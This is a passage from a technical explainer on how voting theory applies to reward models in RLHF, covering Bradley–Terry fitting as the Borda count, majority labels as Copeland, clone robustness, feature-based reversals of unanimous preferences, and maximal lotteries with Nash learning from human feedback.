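| Copeland | No | No |

To prove this for scoring rules, let the probability of a ballot when W is the best option be proportional to 2ˢ, where *s* is the number of points the ballot gives W. Multiplying these probabilities over all voters gives a number proportional to 2 to the power of W's total score, so the option with the highest score is the most likely to be best. For Borda with three options, a voter ranks the best option first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7.

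Conitzer and Sandholm tested whether a rule could have such a model by combining groups of voters. Under such a model, if the votes of two separate groups both favor the same answer, their combined votes must favor it too. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice, fails this test. Suppose that in one group, 6 people rank Y, X, Z, 4 rank X, Y, Z, and 3 rank Z, X, Y. Z is eliminated and X beats Y by 7 to 6. In a second group with Y and Z swapped, X wins again. But when the groups are combined, Y and Z have 9 first places each and X has 8, so X is eliminated first.

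Assuming that there is one correct answer doesn't settle whether to use Condorcet's or Borda's approach. In the example where 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, the Borda error model makes B more likely to be best, while the Kemeny ranking puts A first. Choosing between them requires evidence about how voters err. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that if voters' errors aren't assumed to be independent, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some pattern of errors.

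The existence of a suitable error model does not show that votes are reports of a true answer. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule maximises total utility, for some way of assigning utilities to ballots, if and only if it is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some error model. For example, the Borda count with three options gives 2, 1 and 0 points to a voter's first, second and third choices. These points can represent how much the voter benefits from each option, or they can represent evidence, with the ballot's likelihoods in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1 depending on whether the true answer is the voter's first, second or third choice.

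### Measuring utility from inconsistent choices

Condorcet used one value of *p* for every pair, but people presumably mix up options of similar value more often than options that differ widely. *Random utility models* account for this. Each option *i* has a fixed utility θᵢ, but a person choosing between two options picks the one with the higher value of θᵢ plus a random error.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed errors in 1927. With a standard deviation of σ for each option, this gives

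P(i over j) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors instead follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(i over j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Duncan Luce reached it in 1959 from an axiom: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. For a choice from any set S, the axiom gives

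P(i from S) = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θₖ), summed over every k in S.

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends this to rankings by treating them as a series of choices, first from all the options and then from those that remain:

P(A, B, C) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B) + exp(θ_C)) × exp(θ_B) / (exp(θ_B) + exp(θ_C)).

To fit the utilities to data, multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices or rankings and find the values of θ that make the product largest. For pairwise choices, with cᵢⱼ the number of times that *i* was chosen over *j*, the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood is

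ln L(θ) = −Σ cᵢⱼ ln(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))), summed over all ordered pairs.

Suppose one person chooses A over B in 73 of 100 trials and B over C in 88 of 100. The log odds are ln(73/27) ≈ 1 for the first pair and ln(88/12) ≈ 2 for the second, so the gap between B and C in this person's utilities is about twice the gap between A and B. The model also predicts that they will choose A over C about 95% of the time, which an experimenter can check. Each answer only ranks two options, but the frequency of the answers measures the gaps between them. A hundred people with identical utilities and independent errors, answering each question once, would supply the same information.

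This works only if people are inconsistent. If someone chose A over B all 100 times, we would learn that the gap is large compared with their errors, but the likelihood would keep rising as the estimated gap grew, so there would be no finite estimate. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) gives the exact condition for finite estimates. However we split the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that at least one ballot ranks above an option in the other group.

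### What the choices leave open

Adding 5 to every θ changes no difference and so no probability. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, which matters more for comparing people. To see why, replace θᵢ with βuᵢ, where uᵢ is the person's utility and β, the *inverse temperature*, measures how closely their choices follow it:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Under this error model, unlimited data can therefore determine the ratios between one person's utility gaps, but not the size of any gap unless β is known.

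If Ann chooses A over B 95% of the time and Ben 73% of the time, her log-odds are about three times his. She may care three times as much, or she may read more carefully. Durand, Pascual and Spanjaard, in *A Non-Utilitarian Discrete Choice Model for Preference Aggregation*, similarly note that in models of this kind the same numbers represent both how good the options are and how reliable the judgments are, whereas Young used separate parameters. In Sen's terms, repeated choices yield cardinal utilities that are not comparable between people. An agent can assume that everyone has the same β, but if that's false, careful people will count for more than careless ones.

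Even the ratios depend on the shape of the errors. Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time and C over D 99% of the time. The gap between C and D is about 11 times the gap between A and B under Bradley–Terry, but about 9 times under Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues say the two models usually fit very similarly in practice. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that normal errors fitted better than Plackett–Luce on an election dataset and a set of sushi rankings, provided the sample wasn't too small. Smaller studies may be unlikely to distinguish the models. For the person with the 73% and 88% choices, Thurstone's model predicts 96% for A over C instead of 95%, and detecting that difference would take well over a thousand trials.

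A bigger worry is that some pairs are easier to compare than others. Almost everyone will choose an answer over a copy of it with a typo, so Bradley–Terry implies a large gap in utility, even though nobody cares much about the typo. Errors can also change over time. Stanford's chapter cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they tired. If annotators see certain questions late in a shift, collecting more votes in the same way won't remove the bias from fatigue.

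### Voters who share errors

Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but they don't make errors independent, because the same cause can affect many voters. For example, a witness who lies convincingly misleads the whole jury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot room among such causes.

In a simple model of shared error, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise ignores the leader. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is π².

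If each of the 101 voters with *p* = 0.6 in the earlier example copies the leader one time in five, the correlation between voters is only 0.04, and each voter is still right 60% of the time. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.68, and the majority is almost never wrong. When the leader is wrong, that probability falls to 0.48. Overall, the majority is right about 74% of the time, down from 98% without copying. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single voter, because the majority in so large a group nearly always agrees with the leader.

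*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a common correction that treats N voters with correlation ρ as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which here reduces 101 voters to about 20. But 20 independent voters would still be right more than 80% of the time, so the correction is too optimistic in this case because it adjusts for the variance of the vote count but not for how the errors arise.

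Language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

If we account for common causes by comparing only cases with exactly the same evidence, voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But the evidence will sometimes be misleading, and then most voters are more likely to be wrong than right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Dietrich and Spiekermann have a more modest theorem for this situation. If helpful evidence of any given strength is at least as common as equally misleading evidence, larger groups are more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability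 that the evidence is helpful plus half the probability that it is neutral. The copying example violates that condition, which is why adding voters could make the group less accurate.

### Voters who differ in accuracy

If some voters are known to be more accurate than others, counting every vote equally wastes information. When there are two options and voters err independently, the most likely answer is the one with the larger total after weighting each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A single voter who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time, because odds of 9 to 1 exceed the five voters' combined odds of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1.

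Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, worked out weights for voters with different amounts of experience. If each voter has sampled both options equally often and all samples are equally noisy, a voter with four times as many samples as another should get twice the weight when voters report only which option is better, and four times the weight when they report the estimated difference as a number.

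Pitis and Zhang acknowledge that unequal weights may be unfair in national elections. An agent that gives more weight to annotators who agree with the consensus faces the same issue. This weighting may filter out mistakes if there is one right answer, but if people want different things, it gives the minority less say.

### Two camps that look like one

Suppose 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 people with opposed values rank C, B, A, and nobody has made a mistake. In a second group, 100 people share one true ranking, A, B, C, but their votes follow Condorcet's model with *p* = 0.6.

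| Answers from 100 people | Two camps | One confused camp (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 60 |
| B over C | 60 | 60 |
| A over C | 60 | 60 |
| All three answers fit A, B, C | 60 | 22 |
| All three answers fit C, B, A | 40 | 6 |
| Answers fit another ranking | 0 | 48 |
| Answers form a cycle | 0 | 24 |

The first three rows are identical. An agent that has only those totals, and assumes all the voters belong to one confused camp, will put the odds that A is better than B at 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. It will treat the preferences of 40 people as errors and grow more confident as more votes come in.

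Bradley–Terry would fit these totals less well, because two utility gaps that each produce 60% would together predict 69% for A over C. But if the camps have 50 people each, every pair splits evenly, and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly by giving all three options the same utility. The fit therefore can't distinguish people with strong and opposite preferences from people who don't care.

The lower half of the table shows that several answers from each person would reveal the two camps. Asking the same question twice also helps. People in the confused group, who make fresh errors each time, would repeat their answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while members of the two camps always would. Neither check is possible if each person answers one question once.

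Even when people repeat their conflicting answers each time they are asked, some of them may be mistaken. Doctors who trained with the same outdated textbook, for example, will keep giving the same wrong answer. Disagreement can also persist because people read the question differently. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers applies a particular voting rule to their disagreement, but it doesn't show why they disagree.

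## Which voting rule does a standard reward model apply?

Under ideal conditions, a standard reward model applies the Borda count. If a developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both answers in each comparison at random from the same list, and lets the reward model give each answer any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Real reward models differ from this ideal in several ways, some of which change the winner.

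### Why the scores follow Borda

Write Pᵢⱼ for the share of people who choose option *i* over option *j*, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function. If every pair comes up equally often, fitting the model means choosing the scores *r* that minimise

L(r) = −Σ Pᵢⱼ ln σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs of different options.

1. For each opponent *j*, two terms contain rᵢ: −Pᵢⱼ ln σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) and −(1 − Pᵢⱼ) ln σ(rⱼ − rᵢ). Together, their derivative with respect to rᵢ is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − Pᵢⱼ, the predicted share minus the actual share.

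2. At the minimum, these derivatives add up to zero, so Σ Pᵢⱼ = Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with both sums over every *j* other than *i*. The left side is option *i*'s Borda score divided by the number of voters. The model can be wrong about each of an option's contests, but its errors must cancel out.

3. Add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, the right side becomes f(rᵢ), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − rₖ), summed over every option *k*, including *i* itself.

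4. The function f is the same for every option, and it is strictly increasing. So one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ rᵢ², which guarantees a finite estimate even when one option wins every comparison. The penalty adds λrᵢ to f(rᵢ), and the sum still increases with rᵢ, so the ranking stays the same.

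The simple derivative in step 1 is specific to the logistic function. With Thurstone's normal errors, each difference between predicted and actual shares would be multiplied by a weight that depends on the prediction, so the match with Borda would no longer be exact.

The equation in step 2 is much older than RLHF. Zermelo published it in 1929 in his work on tournaments, where it means that the model predicts as many wins for each player as the player actually had. Halpern and colleagues trace its later history. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford in 1957. The early authors all assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues compared Zermelo's ranking with Borda's and stated the theorem in nearly its present form.

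If the results do come from a single Bradley–Terry model, the theorem is harmless, because utilities, majority votes and Borda scores all give the same order. It matters when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example. Another is the annotator's instructions: one Anthropic dataset combines comparisons of how helpful two answers are with comparisons of how harmless they are. The reward model has to average over all of this, and Borda is how it averages. (If people also choose inconsistently, the shares depend on how sure each person is, which a later section covers.)

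### Fitting the running example

In the running example, 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A. If we compare each pair equally often and fix A's score at 0, the best fit gives B a score of about 0.53 and C about −0.99.

| Contest | Actual share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are off by 18 percentage points, but they satisfy the equation in step 2. A's predicted shares add up to 37 + 73 = 110, B's to 63 + 82 = 145, and C's to 27 + 18 = 45. These sums are the Borda scores from the first section.

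The reward model ranks B first even though 55% of people prefer A to B. B beats C unanimously, so the model has to put B far above C. A beats C only narrowly, so the model can't put A nearly as far above C. The scores that best fit all three results on a single scale put A between B and C.

Without C, A would win. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that a Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair always gives the majority's choice the higher score. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the log odds, here ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20 in A's favour. In the three-way fit, the scores stay finite despite B's unanimous win over C, because most voters prefer A to B and some prefer C to A.

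The next step of RLHF trains a policy using these scores. Under ideal training, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(*k* × score), where a larger *k* lets the policy move further from that model. If A, B and C start out equally likely, then at *k* = 1 the policy chooses B about 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. At *k* = 5 it chooses B about 93% of the time, so an answer with a narrow lead in Borda score can be chosen almost every time.

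Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the same logistic loss to an implied score, the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised an answer's probability. In the ideal case, then, this factor is larger for answers with higher Borda scores.

### Majority labels give Copeland

Many developers collect several labels for each pair, keep the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. Every Pᵢⱼ becomes 1 or 0, so an option's Borda score is now the number of majority contests it wins, which is how Copeland's rule scores options.

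In the running example, A now has two wins, B one and C none. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 to keep the scores finite, the fit gives A about 1.76, B 0 and C −1.76. Seemingly routine data cleaning has changed the winner from B to A. It has also removed the difference between a 55–45 result and a unanimous one, which was the only hint in the data about how strongly the minority feels.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens all reward-model training to finding a Copeland winner. That fits training on majority labels, but with the full set of labels the theorem gives Borda. If only one person judges each pair, both descriptions are correct, because the only label is also the majority label. The result then depends on which person the developer happened to ask about each pair. However, a reward model that gives similar answers similar scores will average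 over many such labels, which brings the result back towards Borda.

An and colleagues try to get other rules by changing the loss instead of the labels. The logistic loss keeps growing as the model gets a comparison more badly wrong. Their "soft Copeland" and "soft Kemeny" losses level off, so the penalty for a wrong comparison is about the same however large the gap between the two rewards. An and colleagues prove that, for each pair taken separately, the soft Copeland loss favours the majority's choice.

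But this loss probably does not produce Copeland's rule when there are many options. Once the loss has levelled off completely, it equals the number of comparisons on which the model disagrees with an annotator, and minimising that number is the Kemeny rule. The two rules agree when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, but can differ when there is a cycle. In the earlier example with 40, 35 and 25 voters, each option wins one contest, so Copeland ties all three, while Kemeny puts A first.

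### The list of candidates affects the winner

A Borda score measures how well an option does against a random opponent, so it depends on who the opponents are. Suppose a randomly drawn answer in the running example is C with probability *q*. B's chance of beating that opponent exceeds A's by 0.5*q* − 0.05 (counting an answer drawn against itself as half a win). B therefore comes first if C makes up more than a tenth of the answers drawn, and A comes first if C makes up less, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both cases and C never wins.

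The theorem also holds only if every option faces the same mix of opponents. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit still matches each option's total wins, but it adjusts for the strength of the opponents, so the scores need not follow the Borda or majority ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Noothigattu and colleagues in which unequal numbers of comparisons make a Bradley–Terry fit contradict a consistent majority ranking.

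In RLHF, the candidates usually come from a language model, which may write the same answer many times in slightly different words. We can add B′, a paraphrase of B, to the earlier cycle with 40, 35 and 25 voters. Voters rank B′ next to B and split evenly over which is better.

| Borda points | A | B | B′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 105 | 110 | – | 85 |
| With B′ added | 170 | 160 | 160 | 110 |

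B wins at first, but loses once a second version of B is added. A beats B by 65 to 35, so each extra copy of B gives A another opponent it does well against. In the Bradley–Terry fit, B's score goes from about 0.07 above A's to about 0.10 below it.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a reward-learning method as robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores as little as we like and gives the two answers almost the same score. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. Their remedy is to minimise

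−Σ wᵢwⱼPᵢⱼ ln σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (λ/2) Σ wᵢrᵢ²,

where the weight wᵢ measures how unusual answer *i* is. To calculate it, represent each possible answer as a point in space, so that similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate.

For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three candidates are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third is added at (0.9, 1), the copy has a weight of about 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original's 0.375, and the other two weights fall only slightly.

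The weighted fit ranks answers by their weighted win rate, Σ wⱼPᵢⱼ. In the example with B′, if A and C have weights of 1/3 each and B and B′ have 1/6 each, the win rates are 0.517 for A, 0.533 for B and B′, and 0.45 for C, which puts B back in first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust as long as nobody's utility changes abruptly between similar answers.

They also tried it on descriptions of Paris. A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard method scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies, it scored those about art highest. With the weighted method, each topic's score was about the same with and without the copies.

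This demonstrates the problem but not how common it is. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to that prompt might not fall into such distinct categories, and that their theory assumes many comparisons for every pair, whereas real annotators often see each answer once. The weights also depend on the similarity measure and on where the boundary of the space is drawn. An odd answer with no others nearby gets a large weight even if hardly anyone would write anything like it.

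### Reward models that work from features

A real reward model can't have an independent score for every answer, because it has to score answers that nobody has compared. Typically, a language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and a final layer computes the score from them.

Ge and colleagues study a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(y) = θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is the list of features and training chooses only the weights θ. Each person's ranking also comes from some weighted sum of the same features, so the features are rich enough to describe every person's ranking. Even so, the learned reward can reverse a unanimous preference.

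In an example built like theirs, answers X, Y and Z have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty people have weights (1, 1), so they rank the answers X, Y, Z. Forty people have weights (−1, 0), so they rank them Z, Y, X. People split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the Bradley–Terry fit spaces the answers evenly, with scores of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The only weights that produce these scores are about (0.27, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the scores.

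We can now add Z′, a slight variation on Z with features (−ε, 2ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. The sixty value Z′ at −ε + 2ε = ε, and the forty also value it at ε. Both groups value Z at 0, so all 100 people prefer Z′. But the learned weights give Z′ a score of about −0.27ε, which is below Z's. Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of X and Y, so that each of the original answers counts equally. They prove that, for small enough ε, the new comparisons barely change the weights and the model still scores Z′ below Z. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

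A model with free scores would never do this, because Borda always respects a unanimous preference. The failure comes from having to use the same weights for every comparison.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the mechanism as a limited budget of weight to divide among the features. Suppose there is one person, with weights (0.2, 1), and three answers with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The person values the answers at 0.2, 0 and 0.08, and so prefers the third to the second. If we require θ to have length 1, the best fit is roughly (1, 0.06), which scores the third answer at −0.09, below the second. The first answer differs a lot from the other two on the first feature, so two of the three comparisons favour putting all the weight there. The second and third answers are so similar that getting their order wrong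 barely affects the loss.

Without the limit on θ, one person's rankings would cause no trouble, because larger weights can fit all of them at once. When people disagree, the weights stay small even without that limit, because a large score gap along a contested direction increases the loss whichever side scores higher. Fitting some comparisons better then means fitting others worse.

### Proposed repairs

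Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward fitted to majority labels reproduces the majority ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and some choice of weights can produce it. But in this setting, no rule that depends only on who wins each majority contest is guaranteed to follow unanimous preferences. Such a rule treats a unanimous result the same as a narrow one, so when the features make it impossible to satisfy every majority, it may violate the unanimous one.

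Their own proposal is called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It works like this:

1. List every pair on which everyone agrees, and allow only rankings that respect all of them.
2. Among the options that some choice of θ can put first under those constraints, put the one with the most majority wins first.
3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue down the list.

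At least one permitted ranking always exists, because each voter's own ranking agrees with every unanimous preference. A computer can check each step efficiently with linear programming. The method follows unanimous preferences and feasible majority rankings, ranks an option first if most voters do, and never demotes a winner because a voter ranks it higher.

The method has drawbacks, though. It replaces ordinary training with a sequence of constrained choices over a fixed list, and it requires knowing which preferences are unanimous. It can also fail a consistency test for combining two groups, which the Kemeny rule passes. Restricting Kemeny to feasible rankings preserves this consistency but loses the guarantee of unanimity, and adding unanimity as a constraint breaks the consistency.

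Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reversal can still occur with more flexible reward models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and bounded parameters. Three voters are enough to produce it. However, they fix the model's size first and then construct data that causes the reversal, using more options for larger models, so the result doesn't imply that a larger model would fail on the same data. A model flexible enough to give every option its own score would again follow the Borda rule.

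Hollender and Kraiczy have more success with changing the data. A linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount, and at least two voters want different things. Even coverage is not enough if some comparisons involve much bigger differences than others. Developers can correct for unequal differences by rescaling, but covering neglected directions may require new comparisons. Under these ideal conditions, the model can still fail to follow the majority's ranking, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If two camps are almost equal in size, a model that always followed the majority would switch entirely from one camp's ranking to the other's when a few people changed sides.

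Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree, so it is unclear how much these reversals matter in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model could then give a higher score to an answer that is worse on all three.

### Do richer features help?

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts. *Embedding loss* comes from features that fail to distinguish between answers people treat differently. *Agreement cost* is the remaining error, which arises because no single set of scores can reproduce the group's preferences, even after allowing for what the features miss.

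Their example has three answers in a cycle, where two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the first and third have the same features, the model has to give them equal scores and predict an even split, although two-thirds of people prefer the third. If all three have different features, the model still can't match the shares exactly. That would take a score gap of ln 2 at every step, so the gaps around the cycle would add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08, but they must add up to zero.

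Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on embedding loss and agreement cost that move in opposite directions as the features become finer. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, finer features reduced embedding loss and raised agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse.

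That conclusion is too strong for a perfectly fitted model. A model with finer features can reproduce any scores that coarser features allow by not using the extra detail, so the lowest achievable total error can't go up. In the three-answer example it stays the same, because the best model predicts an even split for every pair in both cases, and the error only moves from one category to the other. The intermediate minimum in the experiments presumably comes from limits on the scores or imperfect fitting. But with finer features, more of the error comes from the group's preferences themselves, and no reward model can remove that part.

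### Consensus or blandness

Halpern and colleagues describe the case for Borda as a preference for breadth. Borda favours answers that do reasonably well against most alternatives with most people, and ranks answers lower if some people love them and others hate them. This is attractive for a chatbot with one default for everybody.

The criticism is that the broadly acceptable answer may be nobody's favourite. Suppose 100 people ask for a wedding toast and see two bold ones, X and Y, a plain one, M, and a weak one, W. Fifty rank them X, M, W, Y and fifty rank them Y, M, W, X. M gets 200 Borda points, X and Y get 150 each, and W gets 100, so M wins without a single first place. If everybody values their favourite at 1, their last choice at 0 and M at 0.8, then M also has the highest average utility. If they value M at only 0.3, either bold toast would be better on average, at 0.5. (A later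 section covers how large such losses can be.)

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training. The mechanism is plausible, but safety training could have the same effect. Separating the two would take an experiment that changes only the aggregation rule.

Borda can also override a majority's first choice, as it does in the running example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar case and calls the result counterintuitive. Borda's defenders value the winner's broad support, but an answer can look broadly acceptable just because a language model generated many poor alternatives.

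Borda also doesn't reliably protect minorities. With only two answers, it is the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather see information about something other than Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave out the Pell Grant information, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

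## What should an agent do when majority preferences form a cycle?

A reward model gives each option one score, and no set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle. In the earlier example, 40 people rank A, B, C, 35 rank B, C, A, and 25 rank C, A, B. To match the majorities, the model must score A above B and B above C. It then also scores A above C, but 60 of the 100 people prefer C to A.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when there are no ties, only a cycle can prevent scores from matching every majority. Without a cycle, the majority contests put the options in a consistent order, and any scores that follow that order match every majority. As the running example showed, the Bradley–Terry fit won't necessarily find such scores. Every longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves,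 so an agent can find out whether there are any cycles by checking the options three at a time.

Borda, Kemeny and Split Cycle each deal with this cycle by overruling a majority. But a policy can also choose at random, which allows another solution.

### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among options, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras in the 1960s and to Fishburn, who developed it in 1984.

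Finding one starts with the *margin matrix*, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the number of people who prefer option *i* to option *j*, minus the number who prefer *j* to *i*.

| Margin of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | −20 |
| B | −30 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 20 | −50 | 0 |

Now imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an option. If they name *i* and *j*, the first player gains Mᵢⱼ points and the second loses the same number, so the game is zero-sum. Someone who always names A loses 20 points a round to an opponent who always names C, and the other fixed choices have the same weakness, as in rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some random mixture never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. That mixture is a maximal lottery. In symbols, a lottery *p* is maximal if

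Σ pᵢ Mᵢⱼ qⱼ ≥ 0 for every lottery *q*, summed over all *i* and *j*.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of A, B and C.

1. The lottery's average margin is 20c − 30b against A, 30a − 50c against B, and 50b − 20a against C. None of these may be negative.
2. All three options need some probability. If *c* were 0, for example, the first margin would require *b* = 0, leaving only A, which loses to C.
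3. Any lottery ties with itself, so the three margins, weighted by *a*, *b* and *c*, add up to zero. Since none is negative and all the weights are positive, each margin must be exactly zero.
4. Therefore c = 1.5b and a = 2.5b. The probabilities add up to 1, so A gets 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

We can check this against each option:

| Opponent | Lottery's average margin |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0 |
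| B | 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × (−50) = 0 |
| C | 0.5 × (−20) + 0.2 × 50 = 0 |

The margin against any other lottery is an average of these three, so it is also zero. An even split does worse, because A beats it by 10/3 points on average.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The results can look odd. B gets the smallest probability even though it has the highest Borda score and 35 first places. C, with the lowest Borda score and only 25 first places, gets 30%.

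When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In the running example, where 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, A beats each of the others by 10 votes, so any lottery that sometimes chooses B or C loses to A. The maximal lottery therefore always chooses A, while Borda chooses B. Removing C doesn't change the lottery, but it changes the Borda winner to A. A maximal lottery always stays maximal when an option it has no chance of selecting is removed. Removing C from the cycle does change the lottery, because A then wins outright.

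### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible answers to write out the matrix. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed approximating the solution by training. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It doesn't have to place all the answers on one scale, so it can represent a cycle. If the preference model fits perfectly, its estimate for one pair doesn't depend on which other answers people compared, whereas a Bradley–Terry score does.

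For two policies π and π′, let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The objective is

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

which means choosing the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Two copies of π* form a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this policy is the maximal lottery if ties count as half a win. When the margin M is a share of the voters, the chance of winning a comparison is ½ + M/2, so both games have the same best strategies. Annotators often have to choose even when they are indifferent, so in practice the result also requires them to choose evenly at random in those cases.

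As in RLHF, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this stage of training. They do so partly because the preference model is likely to be more accurate on answers similar to those in its training data. The game becomes

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

where KL(π, μ) is the average of ln(π(y)/μ(y)) over answers drawn from π, and τ sets the size of the penalty. This game always has exactly one equilibrium.

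The penalty can change the result considerably. Suppose the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often. In the cycle, the equilibrium at τ = 0.01 is about 51% A, 21% B and 28% C, close to the maximal lottery. At τ = 0.1 it is about 44% A, 32% B and 24% C, so B is now more likely than C. In the running example, the policy at τ = 0.1 chooses A only about 55% of the time and B 41%, so A is certain only when the penalty is negligible.

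The training loop works like this:

1. Draw a prompt and let the current policy write an answer, y.
2. Let an opponent write another answer, y′. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β. At β = 0 it is an exact copy of the current policy.
3. Use the preference model to estimate P(y ≻ y′).
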